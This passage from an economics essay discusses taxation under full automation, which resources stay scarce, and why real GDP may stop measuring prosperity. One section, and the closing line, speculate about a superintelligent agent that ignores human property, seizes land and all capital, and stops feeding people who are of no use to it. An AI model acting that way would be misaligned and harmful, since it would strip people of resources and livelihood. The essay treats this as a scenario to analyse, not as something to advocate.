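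Albrecht adds that people would save less even if the tax were worldwide. Less saving means fewer machines, so workers who still need machines produce and earn less, and they end up paying for the tax. He is right about the years before full automation. Afterwards, the wage in Restrepo's model depends on the cost of computing, not the number of machines, so the tax would mainly slow growth. A 50% tax on capital income would reduce growth from 0.39 to 0.19 a year under the Ramsey rule, with Binder's return, a discount rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 1.5.

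Trammell and Patel accept this drawback. They note that in an AK economy, a flat consumption tax paid out equally to everyone would avoid it, because the tax takes the same share whether people spend now or later. But such a tax would leave ownership, and the power that comes with it, concentrated among a few people. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource and sharing what it earns.

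### What stays scarce

With unlimited engineering, designs and software would cost almost nothing to copy, and manufactured goods would cost little more than the energy, materials and space they use. Other things would stay scarce for reasons that better engineering could not remove.

| What stays scarce | Why engineering can't make it plentiful |
|---|---|
| Energy | Nobody can create it, and Earth can lose only a limited amount of heat without warming. |
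| Matter | Each region has a fixed number of atoms, and collecting them takes energy. |
| Sites | Two machines can't stand in the same desert or share an orbital slot. |
| Time | No signal travels faster than light, and every process takes some minimum time. |
| Status | Only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth. |
| Human attention | Eight billion people have about 128 billion waking hours a day between them. |
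| Originals | A perfect copy of a painting has a different history from the one the artist touched. |

More people would mean more human attention, but each person also needs energy and space. Richer people would bid up the price of things that confer status without increasing the supply. Trammell and Patel imagine quadrillionaires competing for the world's most beautiful beach.

Machines as well as people need energy, matter and sites, so the owners of these resources would collect rent from the whole economy. Trammell and Patel expect natural resources' share of income to stay low for a long time, then rise towards 100% as solar panels and factories fill the world. At Binder's growth rates, this could take decades or less.

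Taxing resources would then work much better than it does today. A tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land, and nobody can move land abroad to avoid the tax. The tax can't raise more than the land earns. That is a serious limit while resources earn 5% of income, but it hardly matters once they earn most of it.

Whether people lived well would depend mostly on who held the rights to energy and land, because those rights would be worth far more than any wage. Machines on Earth could release about 10,000 terawatts of heat before warming the planet by 6 K. Divided equally among eight billion people, that would be about 1.3 megawatts each, or 30,000 kWh a day, compared with the basket weaver's 8 kWh.

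### An agent that ignores human property

Land rights have value only if someone enforces them. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, that people debating the economics of AI often leave key assumptions unstated, and that some of these are false. Lasting human ownership is one such assumption. A reader of Trammell and Patel's essay argues that AI systems would end up with nearly all capital even under existing law, because new kinds of capital would appear quickly and AI systems would know best which to buy.

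Trammell and Patel think people could keep political power after their work stopped being important, because they could still do great damage, for example with engineered diseases. The same reader replies that such diseases threaten people more than machines, and would give a state that runs on machines a reason to control its population more tightly. The reader's argument is the stronger one in the case of a superintelligent agent, because the agent could do all the work of an army and a police force itself.

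If the agent recognised no human property, it would have no reason to pay wages or rent. It would still calculate shadow prices, but it would treat a person like a machine, with an output and upkeep. The basket weaver produces 8 kWh of value a day and needs at least 11 kWh of food. An agent that cared only about paperclips would stop supplying the food and, as earlier sections described, would also want the land. An agent that cared about people would feed and house them even if their work was worth nothing to it. The shadow wages and prices would be the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from them how people would live.

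## Whether output can still be measured

To say that output grew by 30%, statisticians have to combine tonnes of steel, hours of computing and haircuts into a single figure, using prices as weights. The choice of weights makes little difference when prices and quantities change by a few per cent a year. It would matter much more if an agent made some goods a thousand times as plentiful and left others as scarce as before.

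### How statisticians add up quantities

Real GDP is GDP with the effect of changing prices removed, but its measured growth depends on which year's prices are used. *Estimating Methods* (2023), a handbook from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, illustrates this with fruit. In one year, people buy 10 apples at 20 cents and 30 oranges at 10 cents. In the next, they buy 20 apples at 25 cents and 20 oranges at 20 cents. At the first year's prices, the total rises from $5 to $6, or 20%. At the second year's prices, it rises from $8.50 to $9, or 6%. Neither set of prices is more correct, so the bureau uses the Fisher index, which multiplies the two growth factors and takes the square root, giving growth of about 13% in this example.

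Suppose computing becomes 1,000 times as plentiful while the number of haircuts stays the same, and people still spend half their money on each.

| | Quantity before | Quantity after | Price before | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of computing | 100 | 100,000 | $1 | $0.001 |
| Haircuts | 10 | 10 | $10 | $10 |

- At the old prices, output rises from $200 to $100,100, or about 500-fold.
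- At the new prices, it rises from $100.10 to $200, or about twofold.
- By the Fisher index, it rises by √(500.5 × 1.998), or about 32-fold.

Using old prices exaggerates the value of output because it values the last hour of computing as highly as the first. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, gives the example of someone turning the oceans into orange juice. At $2 a litre, the juice would be worth about 20 million times the world's yearly output, but it would actually be free, and people would not be millions of times better off.

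A single comparison between distant years can mislead even with the Fisher index. Suppose the price of computing fell by a factor of a million instead of a thousand, as it would if the elasticity of substitution between the two goods were 0.5. Comparing only the first and last years would then show 22-fold growth. Calculating growth for each of ten years and multiplying the results would show only 2.1-fold growth, because computing's share of spending would fall each year.

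This method is called chaining. According to the Federal Reserve economist Whelan, the US government adopted it in 1996, using the formula Irving Fisher advocated in 1922. Brookings (2018) describes the theoretical ideal, the Divisia index, which updates the weights continuously.

### Goods that did not exist before

A new good has no price in the year before its invention, so statisticians can't directly compare that year's prices with the next year's. They usually start counting the good once people are buying it, which leaves out the gain from its becoming available.

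William Nordhaus showed in the 1990s how large such omissions can be by measuring the price of light itself instead of the prices of candles, lamp oil and bulbs. Ordinary price indexes tracked each product while people used it, but largely missed the fall in the cost of light when people switched to a better product. Nordhaus found that these indexes had overstated the rise in the price of light since 1800 by a factor of roughly a thousand.

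Estimates for the whole economy vary widely. Greenwood and Uysal's *New Goods and the Transition to a New Economy* (2005) accounts for new goods and finds that American welfare grew by at least 1.5% a year between 1800 and 2000, and perhaps by as much as 10%. Over two centuries, the lower rate gives a 20-fold gain and the higher one a gain of nearly 200 million-fold. Most growth models leave out new goods, and Trammell argued in an earlier paper that they therefore understate the benefits of growth (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods*, 2023).

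Better data could fix part of this. Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues ask people how much money they would accept to give up a product, including free software, and add those amounts to GDP. But even with perfect surveys, chained GDP can depend on the order in which changes happen.

Suppose an economy at first produces only food. Then food becomes 1,000 times as plentiful, and somebody invents concerts. The number of concerts grows until people spend nine times as much on concerts as on food. Total spending on food always equals the price of one concert, however plentiful food is.

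| Order of events | Growth in the first step | Growth in the second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food becomes plentiful, then concerts arrive | 1,000-fold | 10-fold | 10,000-fold |
| Concerts arrive, then food becomes plentiful | 10-fold | 2-fold | 20-fold |

Both histories begin and end with the same goods. In the first, food accounts for all spending while it becomes plentiful. In the second, it accounts for only a tenth, so the same thousandfold increase in food only about doubles GDP (1,000 to the power 0.1 is about 2). In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell concludes that "real GDP is not a quantity". His interviewer compares it to work in physics, which depends on the path taken as well as the start and end points.

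The order never matters if everyone has the same unchanging tastes and divides spending in the same proportions at every income. In reality, poor people spend a larger share of their budget on food than rich people do. GDP has still risen along with most other signs of prosperity over the past two centuries, but Trammell argues that this correlation doesn't show which of two futures would be better.

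### When GDP and physical capacity grow at different rates

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, describes an economy that makes one good and grows 2% a year. Full automation raises production growth to 30% a year and makes a second good possible. People already have enough of the first good, so for 14 years all the extra capacity goes into the second, until they spend 66 times as much on it as on the first. After that, output of the first good doubles every year while output of the second stays constant. Because the first good receives only 1/67 of spending, GDP grows by 1.5% a year, more slowly than before automation. Without the second good, GDP would double every year, although people would be worse off.

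In a more extreme model, Trammell lets the output of each good become infinite at its own date. By the time a good is free, people have moved their spending to newer ones that are still scarce, much as readers who can copy *The Canterbury Tales* for free still buy new books. GDP grows at a constant rate throughout. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2025) uses a related mechanism, in which a constant number of new goods appears each year, to explain steady growth in the past.

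In discussing AI, *What do GDP growth curves really mean* (Wentworth, 2021) similarly argues that real GDP could look smooth even after a huge jump in technology, because whatever had not become cheap would dominate the figures. This resembles Baumol's cost disease, except that new goods can keep creating bottlenecks after machines do all the work.

GDP can also grow quickly without a matching increase in physical production, because statisticians count better quality as a larger quantity. If people spent half their income on computer-generated entertainment, and each year's entertainment was twice as good as the last for the same money, GDP would grow 41% a year even with no new mines or power stations. Removing a slow-growing good from the market can also raise measured growth. Trammell notes that if rented beaches were the bottleneck, banning their rental would make GDP growth explode,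 even though people would lose their beach holidays.

He gives about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply will limit GDP growth to at most ten times its present rate. If machines do everything, he bases his central case on octopuses, which can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. This means doubling every 20 days, close to Binder's 16-day limit for a solar power system. But new goods could make GDP grow much more slowly or quickly than the machines. His median forecast for peak growth is only about ten times today's rate.

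Jess Riedel, commenting on the 2025 essay, replies that slow GDP growth after full automation would imply that whoever controlled the economy had odd wants. If even some people wanted enormous computers or journeys to other galaxies, they would keep buying what machines could make in abundance. This objection is strong for an agent with one unlimited goal. A paperclip maker has a single set of tastes and always wants more of the same thing, so it can measure output by counting the paperclips its resources could make, and the order of events cannot distort that measure.

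### Production that nobody sells

GDP counts only final goods, as an article on Econlib explains. It does not separately count what firms use up in making them, such as the flour in a loaf of bread, because the price of the final good already includes it. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes how this makes AI hard to see in the accounts, since much of the computing that data centres sell becomes an input to other firms' products.

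One company could therefore buy every mine, foundry and factory without changing GDP, as long as it still sold the same final goods. Output becomes harder to measure when the company keeps what it makes. An agent that reinvested everything would make machines only for its own use, so they would never have a sale price.

Statisticians already value some unsold products by adding up what they cost to make. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the 2025 System of National Accounts, the international standard, does this for data that firms collect and use themselves, and counts the result as investment. The method works because firms pay wages and buy supplies at market prices. In an economy run by one agent, a generator would be made with machine tools and other generators, which would be made the same way. Without wages or purchases at any stage, statisticians would have no dollar amounts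 to add up.

The agent's shadow prices could replace part of what is missing. In the earlier von Neumann example, one machine tool was worth 1.618 generators, so a statistician could express the whole economy's output in generators. Outsiders would need the agent's records to do this, and they couldn't compare the total with a human economy's output unless the two economies traded.

### Output that no person consumes

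GDP counts a new machine as final output, although people don't consume it, because it is expected to eventually help make something they want. GDP would count the agent's machines in the same way even if they only ever made more machines.

GDP could begin to diverge from people's incomes much earlier. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) defines "Ghost GDP" as the amount by which output growth exceeds growth in workers' income. In its model, GDP and company profits can keep rising while the part of the economy that depends on workers' spending shrinks, though the paper acknowledges that cheaper goods would offset some of this loss. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues more broadly that two economies with similar production could give people radically different lives.

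Trammell has calculated how far production still depends on people. He traces each dollar spent on a product back through its whole supply chain to find how much goes to owners of capital and how much to workers. If the owners of capital received all of it, the product could still be made after everyone on Earth had died. For American semiconductors, capital's share is about half and has barely changed.

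To measure whether people are better off, Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, use the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. Someone whose life has improved has more to lose and should pay more. Their formula is

welfare growth = growth in the value of a life + discount rate − interest rate

The interest rate corrects for changes in how much an extra dollar is worth to people. Between 1940 and 2024, the value of an American life grew 6.0% a year. With a discount rate of 1% and an average interest rate of 4.7%, welfare grew 2.3% a year, or about sevenfold over the whole period. Under the usual method, which applies a utility function with a ceiling to consumption growth, welfare only doubled.

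These results are preliminary, and an error of one percentage point in the interest rate changes estimated welfare growth by the same amount. The formula would stop working if people no longer earned wages or bought safety, and it can't measure output that the agent makes for itself.

### Counting energy, mass, computation or robots

Physical quantities can be measured without prices, so they could replace GDP in an economy without markets. But each one omits some real gains and includes some changes that are not gains.

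| Measure | Real gains it leaves out | False gains it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Energy captured | An LED gives several hundred times as much light per joule as a candle | A wasteful smelter uses more energy than an efficient one |
| Mass processed | Binder's thin solar film does the work of much heavier panels | As copper ore runs out, miners crush far more rock for each tonne of metal |
| Computation | Better software gets the same result from fewer operations | A useless calculation counts as much as a useful one |
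| Number of robots | One robot may work faster or do more kinds of work than another | The metal in one robot could make 125 robots a fifth as long |

Measuring computing output by counting operations would already produce a large error. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the computing used to train leading AI models has grown about 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year. If both trends lasted five years, the number of operations would grow about 1,800-fold, but the models would improve as much as if computing had grown 450,000-fold with today's algorithms.

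Energy is probably the best of the four measures for a superintelligent agent. Binder uses it to measure the size of an automated economy, and Trammell recommends it for tracking how fast a civilisation uses up the universe's resources. It becomes more reliable at technological maturity, when the agent gets as much from each joule as physics allows. Even then, it can't show what the agent is making or whether anyone benefits.

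During balanced growth, the choice of measure hardly matters. In von Neumann's fastest-growing economy, the output of every good rises at the same rate, so measuring output in dollars, tonnes, joules or robots gives the same growth rate, however the goods are weighted. Binder's growth rate of 0.59 a year is therefore meaningful even without market prices. The measures diverge when the agent changes its mix of industries, improves its designs or starts devoting resources to its final goal.

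### How long real GDP would stay useful

GDP would still measure output reasonably well in the first years of an industrial explosion. Trammell accepts that it works well over short periods, when the kinds of goods people buy are roughly fixed. In Binder's first doubling, which takes four years, most of the growth would come from existing industries such as machinery and metals. If firms still sold those machines and people still earned and spent money, statisticians could value the output in the usual way. Governments would also need the figures to forecast tax revenue and judge whether they could repay their debts.

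Comparisons would become harder to interpret over longer periods. At 30% growth and with a constant population, output per person would rise as much in about eleven years as it did in the United States between 1870 and 2014, when cars, antibiotics and computers all appeared. After 25 years, output would be about 700 times its starting level. Trammell says he has no idea how people that rich would choose between more of the same goods and new kinds of goods, and the growth rate depends on that choice.

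Real GDP could also become meaningless much sooner, on the day an agent took control of all property and stopped trading, even if its factories kept making the same goods.
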